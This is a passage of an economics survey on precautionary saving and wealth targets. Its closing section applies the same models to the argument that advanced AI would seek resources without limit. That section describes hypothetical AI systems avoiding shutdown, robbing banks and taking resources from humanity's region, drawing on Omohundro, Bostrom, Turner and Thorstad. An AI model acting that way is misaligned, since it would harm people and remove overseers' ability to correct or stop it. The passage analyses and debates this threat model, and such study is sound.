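Howitt and Özak tried a crude version of this. They arranged consumers in a ring and let each one average its own revised rule with its neighbors', without checking whether the neighbors were doing well. In some simulations, the time needed to bring the loss down to 0.5% fell below 100 years.

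Yildizoglu, Senegas and colleagues (2014) were less optimistic. In their simulations, neither adaptive learning nor imitation led to satisfactory saving, and agents did better only when they formed expectations using a mental model that improved over time. This is compatible with Howitt and Özak's result if imitation mainly spreads what people already know. Howitt and Özak's consumers get useful feedback from the Euler equation every year, so they learn things their neighbors can usefully copy.

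### Savers in the laboratory

Experimenters can give people a saving problem with a known solution and see how they do. In *Precautionary saving and social learning across generations*, Ballinger, Palumbo and Wilcox (2003) put subjects into "families" of three. Each subject had a working life of 60 periods with random income and a payoff that rewarded prudence. The second member of a family watched the first for 20 periods before starting, and the third later watched the second. In some families, they could also talk to each other.

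Duffy reports in a survey of laboratory macroeconomics that subjects in the experiment spent too much early in life and had too little left later. They reacted too strongly to recent changes in income, though they did save more when income was riskier. The third generation of subjects came significantly closer to the optimum than the first. In a 2011 follow-up, Ballinger and colleagues found that the median subject planned only three periods ahead.

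Alexander Brown, Zhikang Eric Chua and Colin Camerer gave 72 students in Singapore and California a harder problem. The students played seven "lives" of 30 periods, with income shocks five times as large as those Carroll had estimated for American households. Past spending also reduced the enjoyment of present spending, as if they had grown used to luxury. Brown (2008) reports in *Investigating Psychology-Influenced Economic Models in Lab, Field, and Theory* that the best plan was usually to save for about 20 periods and then start drawing on the reserve.

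Half the students learned only from their own experience. In their first life they spent far too much until about period 20, but by their fourth life their spending no longer differed significantly from the optimum, given what they had left. The other half first saw the records of the most successful earlier student, the least successful one and one chosen at random. These students did about as well in their first life as the first group did from the fourth life onward.

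The students had only four lives, or 120 periods, in which to learn, far less than a million years. But they had detailed instructions, knew how income was determined, and used a spreadsheet that showed how many points each choice would earn and how much cash it would leave. This let them reason about the problem as well as learn from results. They were also unusually good at mathematics, so Brown treats their performance as an upper limit on what ordinary consumers could manage.

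The researchers then replaced money with cola and recruited 52 thirsty students. Students who received each drink immediately got 179 ml in total, while those who had to wait ten minutes for each drink spent less in the early periods and got 226 ml. The published version, *Learning and Visceral Temptation in Dynamic Saving Experiments* (2009), estimates that the students gave later drinks only 60% to 70% of the weight of an immediate one, on top of ordinary discounting. This preference for immediate rewards can keep people from following the best plan even when they understand it.

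A more recent experiment, *Liquidity Constraints, Income Variance, and Buffer Stock Savings* (Duffy and Orland, 2025), found the opposite error. It gave 150 students in California 30 simulated lives of three periods each. The students could always borrow in the first period, but in half of the lives they could not borrow in the second. They saved too much in the second period in every version of the experiment, up to five times the predicted amount. Duffy and Orland attribute this mainly to a dislike of debt. When the theory predicted saving, 69% to 85% of decisions were to save, but when it predicted borrowing, only 52% to 63% were to borrow. Errors shrank by 13% to 25% as the students gained experience.

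In both kinds of experiment, people let their spending follow their income too closely. This makes them save too little in the longer experiments, where the best plan is to build a large reserve, and too much when the best plan is to borrow after a low income. Duffy and Orland's students saved 0.36 to 0.50 of each extra unit of first-period income, when they should have saved 0.58 to 0.67. Duffy and Li (2016) reached a similar conclusion in *Lifecycle Consumption Under Different Income Profiles*, where the data fit best if some people follow the optimal plan and the rest spend whatever they earn each period.

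Watching others does not always help people learn to save. Duffy (2015) notes in *Experimental Macroeconomics* that people improved when they learned from an earlier generation, but in an experiment by Enrica Carbone and Duffy, they did not improve when they learned from their peers. An earlier generation can pass on a lifetime of experience, while peers are usually still making the same mistakes.

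### Artificial savers

In 1999, Martin Lettau and Harald Uhlig gave artificial learners a saving problem with only two possible levels of consumption and three of wealth. The agents kept a score for each rule and adjusted it after every use, based on the utility just received plus the discounted score of the next rule they used. Even in this small problem, the scores did not match the rules' true long-term value, so in the long run the agents still used the rule of spending everything and saved too little.

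*Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (2025) gives learning agents a problem much closer to Deaton's. Income moves between two levels and βR is below 1, so a fully informed agent would hold only a precautionary reserve. The learners always make the best choice according to their current estimates, so if they hold too much or too little, it is because they misjudge what savings are worth, not through carelessness or temptation.

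Language models learn mostly from text rather than from living with the results of a saving rule, and early tests showed weaknesses in their calculations. *STEER-ME* (2025), a set of microeconomics questions, includes problems about smoothing consumption over time. In 36% of its wrong answers to these problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet discounted two years of future income as if all of it arrived after one year. This error overstates the household's wealth and how much it can spend. Much newer models have since replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the questions tested its arithmetic rather than its own willingness to save.

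*AI Financial Advice* (August 2026) simulates households that follow a language model's advice throughout their lives. The model recommends spending less than income in every working year, so the households are wealthy by retirement. Its advice implies unusually high patience. It also relies on simple rules of thumb. 31% of the saving rates it recommends are multiples of 10%, and 34% of the dollar amounts are multiples of $5,000.

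These households accumulate a lot but make little use of it as a buffer. When a worker loses a job and income drops by about half, the recommended spending also drops by about half. A consumer at Allen and Carroll's target, with just three months' income in reserve, would cut spending by only about a quarter if income halved for a year. The model's advice therefore has households save more than a precautionary target requires, without giving them the protection that would justify it. The advice also includes withdrawals, so it does not amount to endless hoarding. Advice to people saving for retirement may also differ from how the same model would manage its own resources.

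### Does limited computation raise or lower the reserve?

Consumers who look only a short way ahead aim for a smaller reserve. If Allen and Carroll's consumer makes a new plan every year, each time as if everything left next year had to be spent then, the target reserve falls from 0.243 to 0.056 of a year's income, or from about thirteen weeks' income to three. This consumer sees how savings would help if next year is bad, but not how they could help again in later years. This fits the early overspending in the longer experiments.

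Not knowing their income risks can instead lead people to hold a larger reserve. *Optimal Savings under Transition Uncertainty and Learning Dynamics* (2026) studies savers who don't know how likely their income is to change from one level to another and who update their beliefs with experience. This uncertainty initially makes them save more, and the wealth they build up helps them smooth their consumption later.

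Whether a simple rule leads to a finite reserve at all depends on how strongly spending responds to wealth. As in Carroll's model, the gap between actual and target cash has to shrink from year to year. Under a straight-line rule without income growth, this requires

k > 1 − 1/R

At 5% interest, k must be above 4.8% for wealth to have a target. Allen and Carroll's best value of 23% is well above that, so a consumer could get k quite wrong and still have a target. But a household that saves 10% of its income every year, however much it already owns, has a k of zero, so its wealth has no target and grows for as long as the household keeps working.

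Consumers in the learning studies learn how large a reserve to hold, but the studies do not test whether they would discover this danger, because every available rule keeps wealth bounded. With no interest, any positive k keeps wealth bounded, and all 400 of Allen and Carroll's rules have a positive k. Howitt and Özak's method also allows only rules that keep wealth bounded.

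## The exact conditions for a finite target (2004–2025)

In Deaton's model, βR must be below 1 for the household's wealth to stay finite. Carroll's model requires growth impatience, which means that the absolute patience factor, (Rβ)^(1/ρ), is below the income growth factor G. A household can meet Carroll's condition without meeting Deaton's. With β = 0.98, R = 1.04 and ρ = 2, βR is 1.019, and without risk the household's consumption would grow by about 1% a year. If its income grows by 3% a year, it still has a target, because the target is a ratio of wealth to income. Its wealth in dollars grows forever, but only as fast as its income.

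The opposite can happen when income shrinks. With β = 0.96, βR is 0.998, so a rich household spends down its wealth by about 0.08% a year. If its income falls faster, by 1% a year, its ratio of wealth to income rises without limit.

Carroll circulated a first general analysis of these conditions in 2004. In the December 2025 version, Carroll and Shanker distinguish several kinds of impatience and recommend that economists stop using the word "patience" without an adjective specifying which kind they mean.

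### When the problem has a sensible solution

A household can have a target only if it has a best plan. Carroll and Shanker, like Deaton, find the spending rule by working backward from a last year of life and moving that year further and further into the future. They call the result degenerate if, as that year moves further away, spending goes to zero or to infinity at every level of cash.

Spending goes to zero if the household always gains by waiting. A household with no income and a safe return spends the share 1 − A/R of its wealth each year, where A is the absolute patience factor. Return impatience requires A/R to be below 1, which makes this share positive. With R = 1.04, β = 0.96 and ρ = 2, A is 0.999 and A/R is 0.961, so the household spends 3.9% of its wealth each year. With these preferences, return impatience fails only if savings lose at least 4% a year.

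A household with income has to pass another test. Its permanent income next year is its permanent income now times Gψ, where ψ is a random shock that averages 1. Suppose it simply consumed its permanent income every year, which Carroll and Shanker call autarky. The total value of that plan is finite if

βG^(1−ρ) · E[ψ^(1−ρ)] < 1

This is the finite value of autarky condition. With ρ = 2, utility is −1/c, so an income that shrinks by 5% a year makes each year's utility about 5% worse than the last. If a household discounted the future by only 4% a year, its discounted losses would grow every year and their sum would be minus infinity. In the baseline, income grows by 3% a year and ψ has a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives a value of 0.941.

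A finite value of autarky and a weak form of return impatience together guarantee a sensible spending rule. The weak form multiplies A/R by q^(1/ρ), where q is the chance of earning nothing in a year. With q at one in 200, the product is about 0.07. In Carroll and Shanker's example, q is one in ten, and the weak condition matters only if savings lose more than 90% a year.

Ordinary return impatience is therefore not necessary when income is risky. Suppose savings decay by 5% a year (R = 0.95) and income does not grow. A is then 0.955, slightly above R, and the share of wealth the household spends falls toward zero as it gets richer. The household still has a target because decay removes 5% of its savings each year. But return impatience and growth impatience cannot both fail, since the value of autarky would then be infinite too.

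### A target for one household or for the whole population

Permanent shocks change the target equation introduced with Carroll's 1992 model. Savings now have to be divided by next year's uncertain income, so a household at its target cash ratio m satisfies

m = (m − c(m)) · (R/G) · E[1/ψ] + 1

E[1/ψ], the factor e^(σ²) in the Italian test of the model, is above 1 even though ψ averages 1. For example, if income is equally likely to rise or fall by 20%, 1/ψ is either 0.83 or 1.25, and the average is 1.04.

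The cash of a very rich household grows by about the factor A, and its income by Gψ. Its ratio is therefore expected to fall only if

(A/G) · E[1/ψ] < 1

Carroll and Shanker call this strong growth impatience. Together with the conditions for a sensible spending rule, it guarantees that each household has a unique target and is expected to move toward it from above or below. Ordinary growth impatience, which leaves out E[1/ψ], provides a weaker guarantee.

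| Condition | Must be below 1 | Baseline value | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite value of autarky | βG^(1−ρ) · E[ψ^(1−ρ)] | 0.941 | A sensible spending rule (with weak return impatience) |
| Return impatience | A/R | 0.961 | The rich spend a positive share of their wealth |
| Growth impatience | A/G | 0.970 | A stable ratio of total wealth to total income |
| Strong growth impatience | (A/G) · E[1/ψ] | 0.980 | A target for each household |

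When permanent shocks are large, the weaker of the last two conditions can hold while the stronger one fails. Carroll and Shanker quadruple the variance of ψ, which doubles its standard deviation to 0.2. E[1/ψ] rises from 1.01 to 1.04, and the strong growth ratio rises to 1.01, so no individual target remains. However much cash a household has relative to its income, it expects that ratio to rise next year.

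With the larger shocks, the target disappears because wealth is measured relative to next year's income. A unit saved is expected to be worth 1.05 units relative to that income, compared with 1.02 in the baseline, although the interest rate is the same. The household also faces more risk, but Carroll and Shanker reject precaution as the explanation because income risk hardly affects a very rich household's saving.

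The population as a whole still has a stable ratio of savings to income. For example, suppose two households each have an income of 1 and savings of 2. One income then falls to 0.8 and the other rises to 1.2, while each household's savings stay at 2. Their ratios are now 2.5 and 1.67, so the average ratio has risen from 2 to 2.08. But the ratio of total savings to total income is still 4 to 2, because the household whose ratio rose now earns a smaller share of total income.

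Carroll and Shanker define a "pseudo-target" that leaves out this effect of division. It is the ratio at which a household's cash, measured in dollars, is expected to grow by the factor G. Its equation is the one above without E[1/ψ]. Growth impatience is enough for it to exist. In the baseline, the pseudo-target lies slightly below the individual target.

### Averages, medians and weights

The lack of an individual target does not mean that households' ratios explode. In 2013 Adam Szeidl proved that the distribution of ratios across a population settles down if

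ln(A/G) < E[ln ψ]

This condition is stricter than growth impatience but looser than strong growth impatience. When ln ψ is normally distributed with variance σ², it requires (A/G) · e^(σ²/2) to be below 1, while the strong condition requires (A/G) · e^(σ²) to be below 1. With the other baseline values unchanged, the size of the permanent shocks determines which conditions hold:

| Standard deviation of permanent shocks | Growth impatience | Szeidl's condition | Strong growth impatience |
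|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.970 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| 0.20 | 0.970 | 0.990 | 1.010 |
| 0.25 | 0.970 | 1.001 | 1.033 |

In the middle row, a very rich household's ratio rises by 1% a year on average, but its median change is a fall of 1%. The average is positive because rare, large drops in income leave a household with enormous wealth relative to what it earns. The distribution is stable because the ratio falls for most households in most years. Its mean must be infinite, though, because a finite average could not stay the same from year to year if every household expected its ratio to rise.

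In the last row, even the median ratio of a very rich household rises. The problem still has a solution, because the value of autarky condition is 0.992, but the distribution of ratios no longer meets Szeidl's test. Total wealth relative to total income is still stable. Karl Harmenberg proved this in 2021 by weighting each household by its permanent income. A household whose income is multiplied by ψ counts ψ times as much the next year, which cancels the ψ in the denominator of its ratio. Among the rich, the weighted ratio is therefore multiplied by A/G each year, whatever the variance of the shocks.

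Carroll conjectured in an earlier draft of his paper that total consumption grows as fast as total income whenever growth impatience holds, and Harmenberg's proof confirmed this. Carroll and Shanker report that the weighting also reduces the number of simulated households needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 100.

Because of this distinction, researchers cannot infer from a stable national ratio of wealth to income that each household is returning to a target, or from a rising average of individual ratios that the country is accumulating too much.

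### How death relaxes the condition

If households live forever and face permanent income shocks, their incomes become more and more unequal without limit, because nothing pulls a household's permanent income back toward the average. Assuming that no shocks are permanent would be a poor solution to this problem, because Norwegian registry data on millions of people suggest that some are permanent, or so persistent that they can't be distinguished from permanent ones.

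In 2017 Carroll and three coauthors showed that the variance of permanent income is finite if newcomers with ordinary incomes replace the people who die and the death rate is high enough relative to the shocks. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.1, the death rate has to be above roughly 1% a year.

Mortality can also keep total wealth finite when households are too patient to have a target. Let L be the chance of surviving the year, and suppose that the wealth of people who die leaves the economy. Carroll and Shanker show that the population's ratio of wealth to income is then stable if

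L · A/G < 1

If households have no income growth, βR = 1.019 and ρ = 2, where β already allows for the risk of death, then A is 1.0096. Growth impatience therefore fails, and a household that lived forever would accumulate wealth forever. If 2% of households die each year, L · A is 0.989, which is below 1. Each survivor keeps getting richer, but deaths remove wealth faster than survivors add to it.

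In a version based on Olivier Blanchard's work, an insurance scheme divides the estates of those who die among the survivors in proportion to their wealth. If L is the probability of survival, this raises a survivor's return from R to R/L, while the risk of death lowers the discount factor from β to βL. The two changes cancel, so the absolute patience factor is the same as for a household that cannot die.

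### When the return itself is random

All these results assume a safe return, but a business owner or shareholder faces a random one. The analysis of permanent income shocks has already shown how a random return can affect savings relative to income. That ratio grows by a factor of R/(Gψ), so a permanent income shock ψ acts mathematically like a shock to the return R.

To see how a very rich household behaves when R is random, suppose it spends a fixed share k of its wealth and can ignore its income. Next year its wealth is R(1 − k) times as large, and so is its consumption. Putting this into the Euler equation gives

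(1 − k)^ρ = β · E[R^(1−ρ)]

If ρ = 2, β = 0.9, and the return R is 1.25 or 0.85 with equal probability, the right side is 0.889, so the household keeps 94.3% of its wealth and spends 5.7%. A good year multiplies its wealth by 1.18 and a bad year by 0.80. The average multiplier is 0.99, so its expected wealth shrinks by 1% a year.

In *The Income Fluctuation Problem and the Evolution of Wealth*, Ma, Stachurski and Toda generalize this calculation. They prove that a stable distribution of wealth exists if the largest share that households save, multiplied by the long-run growth factor of average returns, is below 1. Here the product is 0.99. With some extra conditions, which ensure that rich households can become poor again, the distribution is unique and the economy approaches it from any starting point.

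Wealth can be stable and still have no ceiling. Ten good years in a row multiply the rich household's wealth by more than five, and a long enough life contains runs of good years of any length. Ma, Stachurski and Toda point out that in many models of this kind, each household's wealth eventually exceeds any finite bound with probability one. It then falls back. If the return were a constant 5%, the same household would save less, its wealth would shrink by about 3% a year, and with bounded income its wealth would have a ceiling.

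Random returns also change how many households are extremely rich. Benhabib (2015), with Alberto Bisin and Shenghao Zhu, showed that enough return risk gives the wealth distribution a Pareto tail. This means that the share of households with wealth above x falls in proportion to x^(−α) when x is large. The exponent α is the power at which average wealth growth among the rich breaks even:

E[(R(1 − k))^α] = 1

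In the example, α is 1.54, so about a third of the households above a threshold are also above twice that threshold, however high it is. Under a normal distribution, that share would be close to zero for high thresholds.

Tails this heavy are common in the data. *Capital and Labor Income Pareto Exponents across Time and Space* (de Vries and Toda, 2021) reports a median exponent of 1.46 for capital income and 3.35 for labor income, based on surveys from 52 countries. At these exponents, about 36% of households above a high capital-income threshold are also above twice that threshold, compared with about 10% for labor income. Surveys record the very rich badly, but the gap is large and appears in most of the samples. The gap is hard to explain with a constant return on wealth, because Stachurski and Toda proved that extreme wealth is then no more common than extreme income.

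Returns differ a great deal between people. Ma, Stachurski and Toda (2018), in *The Income Fluctuation Problem with Capital Income Risk*, cite Norwegian tax records in which individuals' average returns have a standard deviation of 14% on financial assets and 8% on net worth. The differences also persist, and richer people tend to earn higher returns, which makes long runs of good returns more likely than in the example.

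### When the rich save nearly everything

The equation for k has no positive solution if β · E[R^(1−ρ)] is 1 or more. In *A Theory of the Saving Rate of the Rich*, Ma and Toda (2021) prove that the share of wealth a household spends then falls toward zero as the household grows richer. The result surprised them because economists had expected rich households with this utility function to spend a constant positive share.

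Raising risk aversion in the previous example, with β and the two returns unchanged, moves the household toward this case:

| ρ | Share of wealth a very rich household spends | Average yearly change in its wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7% | −1.0% |
| 3 | 3.1% | +1.8% |
| 4 | 0.9% | +4.0% |
| 5 | Falls toward zero | Approaches +5.0% |

By the usual test the household is impatient in every row, since β times the average return is 0.945. Yet at ρ = 4 its wealth grows over an ordinary pair of years, one good and one bad. A rich enough household is then more likely to keep accumulating wealth than to fall back toward a modest reserve. This can happen while the household is still spending, as long as it spends less than its investments earn.

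Income risk cannot have this effect with the same utility function, because it matters less as wealth grows. Risk to the return grows in proportion to wealth, so a billionaire and a shopkeeper could both lose 15% of everything they own. Sandmo found that such risk makes people save more if ρ is above 1. Ma and Toda show that the share spent always stays positive if ρ is 1 or below. They also show that income does not affect the limiting share.

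Without return risk, the share can reach zero only if R is below 1, as in the example of decaying savings. Moderate return risk can also bring it to zero. For example, if returns are lognormal with an average of about 3% and the household discounts the future at 4% a year, the share falls toward zero when the standard deviation of the log return is at least 26% for ρ = 2, or 15% for ρ = 4.

Ma and Toda calibrated a model to the United States, with employed workers, unemployed workers and entrepreneurs. Entrepreneurs put 64% of their wealth into risky assets. The share spent by the rich falls toward zero when risk aversion (ρ) is above about 3. The Pareto exponent of wealth is 3.7 with ρ = 2 and 1.7 with ρ = 4, which is much closer to an estimate of 1.5 for American wealth.

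Wealth in this model has a stable distribution even at ρ = 4. Households sometimes stop being entrepreneurs and earn only the safe rate, and heirs pay a 40% estate tax. As a result, wealth would shrink on average by about 1% a year relative to the growing economy even if nobody spent any of it. As with mortality, these limits on accumulation come from outside the household's preferences. The 1% margin is thin, so somewhat higher returns or a lower estate tax could eliminate it.

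The calibration shows that the mechanism can work, but economists dispute whether it explains real saving. Gaillard, Hellwig and colleagues argued in 2023 that plausible parameter values violate the condition for spending to fall toward zero. Ma and Toda cite this criticism in later work as a reason to consider another explanation.

### When wealth is valued for itself

Carroll had proposed that explanation in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, a chapter published in 2000. He argued that the richest households save more than they could want for their own or their heirs' consumption, and that they behave as if they value wealth itself, or the power and status that come with it. Economists call this the capitalist spirit, after Max Weber.

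Ma and Toda (2025), in *Optimal Savings with Preference for Wealth*, give a general proof of what such a preference does. Each year's utility has two parts, one from consumption c and one from wealth w:

c^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ) + b · w^(1−δ)/(1−δ)

Here b is the weight on wealth, and δ determines how fast the marginal utility of wealth falls as wealth rises. If δ equals 1, the second part is b · ln w. A bequest motive has much the same form.

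Two periods are enough to see why δ matters. Let ρ = 2, β = R = 1 and b = 1, with no income and no risk. Without the preference for wealth, the household would spend half its wealth in the first period. With it, the share spent in the first period is as follows:

| Wealth | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 41% | 38% |
| 10 | 26% | 41% | 48% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 41% | 49.8% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 41% | 50.0% |

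When δ is below ρ, the value of another unit of consumption falls faster than the value of another unit of wealth, so a rich enough household prefers to keep almost everything. When δ is above ρ, the value of another unit of wealth falls faster, and rich households behave as if they had no desire for wealth itself. The relative strength of the two desires stays constant only when δ equals ρ.

Ma and Toda prove that the same three cases arise over an infinite horizon with random income, returns and discounting. If δ is below ρ, the share of wealth spent falls toward zero as wealth grows, for any positive b, and spending grows no faster than w^(δ/ρ). With δ = 1 and ρ = 2, a hundredfold increase in wealth raises spending at most about tenfold once wealth is high enough. Unlike their earlier result, this one doesn't require risky returns.

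An infinite-horizon example shows what this means for a target. Leave out income and risk, and let R = 1.04, β = 0.96 and ρ = 2. Without a preference for wealth, the household slowly spends what it has. With one, its wealth stays constant if it spends exactly the interest and the Euler equation holds, which requires

w^(ρ−δ) = (1 − βR) · (R/(R − 1))^ρ / (βRb)

The right side equals 1.08/b. With δ = 1 and b = 0.01, wealth stays constant at 108. A household with less runs its wealth down because impatience outweighs its desire for wealth, while one with more accumulates forever even though βR is below 1, so 108 is not a target. Lowering β to 0.94 raises this dividing line to about 1,550 but does not remove it.

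With δ = 3 and b = 1, the same equation gives a constant level of 0.92. This one is a real target, because poorer households save toward it and richer ones spend down to it. A preference for wealth can therefore raise the reserve without making it infinite. If δ equals 2, like ρ, wealth grows forever when b is above 1.08 and shrinks when b is below 1.08, whatever the starting level.

When δ is below ρ, a weak preference for wealth is hard to detect in ordinary behavior. With δ = 1, cutting b from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the dividing line from 108 to about 10,800. A household that never came near that level would spend down its wealth much like a household with no preference for wealth.

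## The argument that AI systems would acquire resources without limit (from 2008)

A household that values wealth for its own sake may accumulate it forever. Since 2008, several researchers have argued that an advanced AI system might do the same without valuing wealth for its own sake, because resources would help it achieve almost any other goal. This argument is part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with many different final goals would pursue the same means.

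### Resources as a means to almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that a system will have them unless something explicitly counteracts them.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, illustrated the argument with a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power and could use money for chess books and tutors. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. It also has a reason to hurry, because getting resources early lets it use them for longer and keeps them from others. Omohundro proposed building systems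 with cooperative goals and restraining them with laws and enforcement, as societies restrain people.

A household can want more resources without wanting a larger reserve. If it spends its whole income every year, it holds no wealth but would still like a higher income. The saving models take income as given and limit only what the household keeps. The chess robot might likewise use resources as soon as it takes them, so wanting only a finite reserve would not by itself stop it from robbing banks.

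In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) rejected the view that a superintelligence without rivals would acquire only enough computing power to run itself. He argued that advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything useful, including faster computation, backup systems and stronger defenses. The cost of acquiring resources would also fall, since building and launching a single self-replicating space probe could begin the colonization of much of the observable universe. Even a system whose goals concerned only its home planet could use distant resources to defend the planet and to calculate how best to run it.

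This argument applies to a system that has the technology to expand using very few resources and faces no powerful opponents. Bostrom accepts that agents without such technology may often find that expansion isn't worth the resources it takes, and that rivals complicate the matter in ways nobody fully understands. The resources a system could acquire are also physically limited, since the accelerating expansion of the universe eventually puts the remaining matter out of reach.

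### Why 32 paperclips might not be enough

The chess robot's goal has no upper limit, so a natural safeguard is to give the system a goal it can complete. In a footnote, Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that they meet the specifications. Each check is worth much less than the one before, but the agent keeps checking as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

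Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* explains that the doubt never disappears because the agent can't completely rule out that it hallucinated the paperclips or has false memories of making them. In the version retold in *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, an agent that has apparently made ten paperclips always gains more by becoming surer that it made them than by stopping.

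This is a precautionary argument, because the agent already has what it wants and gathers more only in case something is wrong. It resembles the inventory problem of the 1950s more closely than the household's. The agent does not need to be prudent or even risk-averse, since it simply maximizes its chance of success. Let d be the probability that it has failed, and suppose that one more test would remove a share a of that doubt. If the test costs k, measured in the same units as the chance of success, the agent should run it only if

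a · d > k

When every test removes the same share of the remaining doubt, d shrinks quickly, and the agent stops after a finite number of tests for any fixed positive penalty k per test. If each test removes nine tenths of the doubt, dividing k by ten adds only one test. With k = 0 the agent never stops, just as a warehouse with free storage and no maximum demand never has enough stock.

Bostrom is therefore right that the agent could acquire resources without limit "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so", an assumption he states in the footnote. A small constant cost would reverse the conclusion. A falling cost might not, but only if it fell about as fast as the benefit of further tests, which Bostrom describes as steeply diminishing.

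The assumption that holding resources has no drawback is less strange for such an agent than it would be for a household. A household that saves gives up consumption, while an agent that cares only about 32 paperclips has no other use for its resources. Impatience does not limit its accumulation either, because the agent is not postponing anything it would enjoy. Any drawback would have to come from something else, such as a penalty for using resources, wear on equipment, or danger.

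Danger can stop the agent even if resources are free. Suppose an attempt to get more would remove all the agent's doubt, d, if it worked, but has a probability p of ruining the paperclips. The attempt makes the paperclips more certain only if p is below d. An agent that is 99.9% sure of its paperclips should refuse any attempt with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining them, and the risk it will accept shrinks as it grows more certain. But if other people threaten the paperclips, d is larger, and the agent has more reason to build defenses.

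### What discounting changes

Bostrom also considers an agent that discounts the future exponentially. Because nothing travels faster than light, its resources can grow only as some power of time, so the present value of distant gains shrinks toward zero. Bostrom argues that this does not by itself make expansion pointless after some date, because the present cost of a probe launched on that date shrinks by the same factor. The comparison between cost and benefit therefore stays the same apart from a constant.

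That constant reflects the delay between launching a probe and using what it collects, and it can determine whether the agent expands at all. Suppose each unit of resources used for a probe returns R units after the delay, and β is the discount factor over the whole delay. If the agent values resources in proportion to their amount, the probe is worth launching only if βR is above 1, which is also the condition under which a patient saver's wealth grows without limit. A sufficiently impatient agent would therefore not begin expanding, although the passage of time alone would never stop an expansion already under way. Over a thousand-year delay, even a 1% annual discount reduces the value of a gain to about 0.004% of its original size. Bostrom grants elsewhere that a very high discount rate could discourage a superintelligence from developing a technology.

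### When taking resources is the best plan

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into theorems. Their agent acts in a universe divided into regions. It can use resources from one region to act in another, and its utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region. It is indifferent to one region, which might be where humans live.

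"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" defines a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in a region that returns all the resources invested in it and gains new ones, such as building solar panels that repay the energy spent on them. If a cheap lunch is available in the region the agent does not care about, and does not interfere with its best plan elsewhere, then at least one of the agent's best plans takes resources from that region. The proof is that adding the cheap lunch to a best plan doesn't change any region the agent cares about, so the new plan is just as good.

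This result shows only that the agent may take the resources. To prove that it must, Benson-Tilsen and Soares also assume that the resources allow a strictly better outcome elsewhere than the agent could reach without them. Every best plan then takes resources from the neglected region. If the agent cares about that region, the conclusion still holds when the gain elsewhere exceeds the largest difference the region's condition could make to the agent's utility.

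In the example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to get a unit of energy or use a unit to change a 0 into a 1, and its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. It burns all the bits, or all but one, in the region it doesn't value, as long as enough 0s remain to change elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer Frank Tipler, who had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful systems would leave humanity alone. They reply that a system that found more resources in space would still have reason to take Earth's, unless doing so would use more resources than it gained. They consider this unlikely, since each square meter of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. Their reply is convincing if the system can still use more energy to improve its outcome, but not if it has already reached the best outcome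 available.

The theorems also leave out the motive of the 32-paperclip agent. Every action in the model has a certain result, so the agent has no doubts to remove and needs no reserve. Unused resources carry over in full from one step to the next, and because only the final state counts, waiting costs nothing. The versions of the argument thus rest on different assumptions:

| Agent | Discounting | Can it have enough? | Cost of getting or keeping more | Opposition |
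|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess robot | None stated | No, more wins are always better | Not considered | Others own resources, and law enforcement may restrain the robot |
| Space colonizer | Allowed | Perhaps, but more defenses always help a little | Small and falling | No serious rivals |
| 32-paperclip agent | Not considered | Only if it could be certain of success | None | Not considered |
| Agent in a divided universe | None, only the final state counts | Yes, at the best reachable outcome | Taking pays for itself, and unused resources do not decay | The agent can predict how any rivals will respond |

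### From keeping options open to hoarding

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues took a different approach, modeling an agent that moves among a finite number of states, collects a reward in each, and discounts later rewards by β. Suppose one choice leads to a larger set of possible futures than another. If the rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting reward schemes favor the first choice as favor the second. Shutdown leaves the agent with a single future, so most reward schemes favor avoiding it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extended this approach to agents that do not find the best plan.

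Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the step from avoiding shutdown to acquiring resources is only a conjecture. Turner and colleagues expect that when the discount factor β is close to 1, the best plans tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. The condition on β matters because a patient agent will give up rewards now for a better position later, while an impatient one may prefer whatever is nearby. But Turner's model, unlike the saving models, contains no stock that could grow, so it leaves open whether the accumulation would ever stop.

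### Useful does not mean worth any price

Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that agents would therefore pursue it, let alone enough of it to permanently disempower humanity. Agents usually have several goals and do not sacrifice all the others for one. Thorstad would find money useful but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because of concern for other people, fairness and the law.

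In effect, Thorstad adds the reason to stop that the 32-paperclip agent lacks. Whether it is strong enough depends on the agent's goal. A slight reluctance to harm people would stop an agent whose gains from further tests are shrinking toward zero. It might not stop one that values the trillionth paperclip as much as the first, because enough paperclips would outweigh any fixed reluctance. Thorstad recognizes this possibility but sees no good argument that developers will build and deploy agents with such extreme values, especially since language models already show considerable moral understanding.

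Turner answers that a system may know exactly what its designers wanted and still not do it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that the human region may not be safe even from an agent that values it. In their example, such an agent still burns nearly all of the region's bits or sets them to 1, whatever arrangement the people living there would prefer.

Thorstad's strongest reply is that training does not pick an agent's goals at random from the reward schemes that Turner and colleagues count. A person who meets an old woman at a crossing could rob, blackmail or murder her, but having so many harmful options does not make the person unlikely to help her across the street. Counting can also give absurd results. If designers replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep forever, then by the same theorem most reward schemes would favor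 going there. A sophisticated agent would presumably see little difference between counting sheep and shutdown, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to its behavior.

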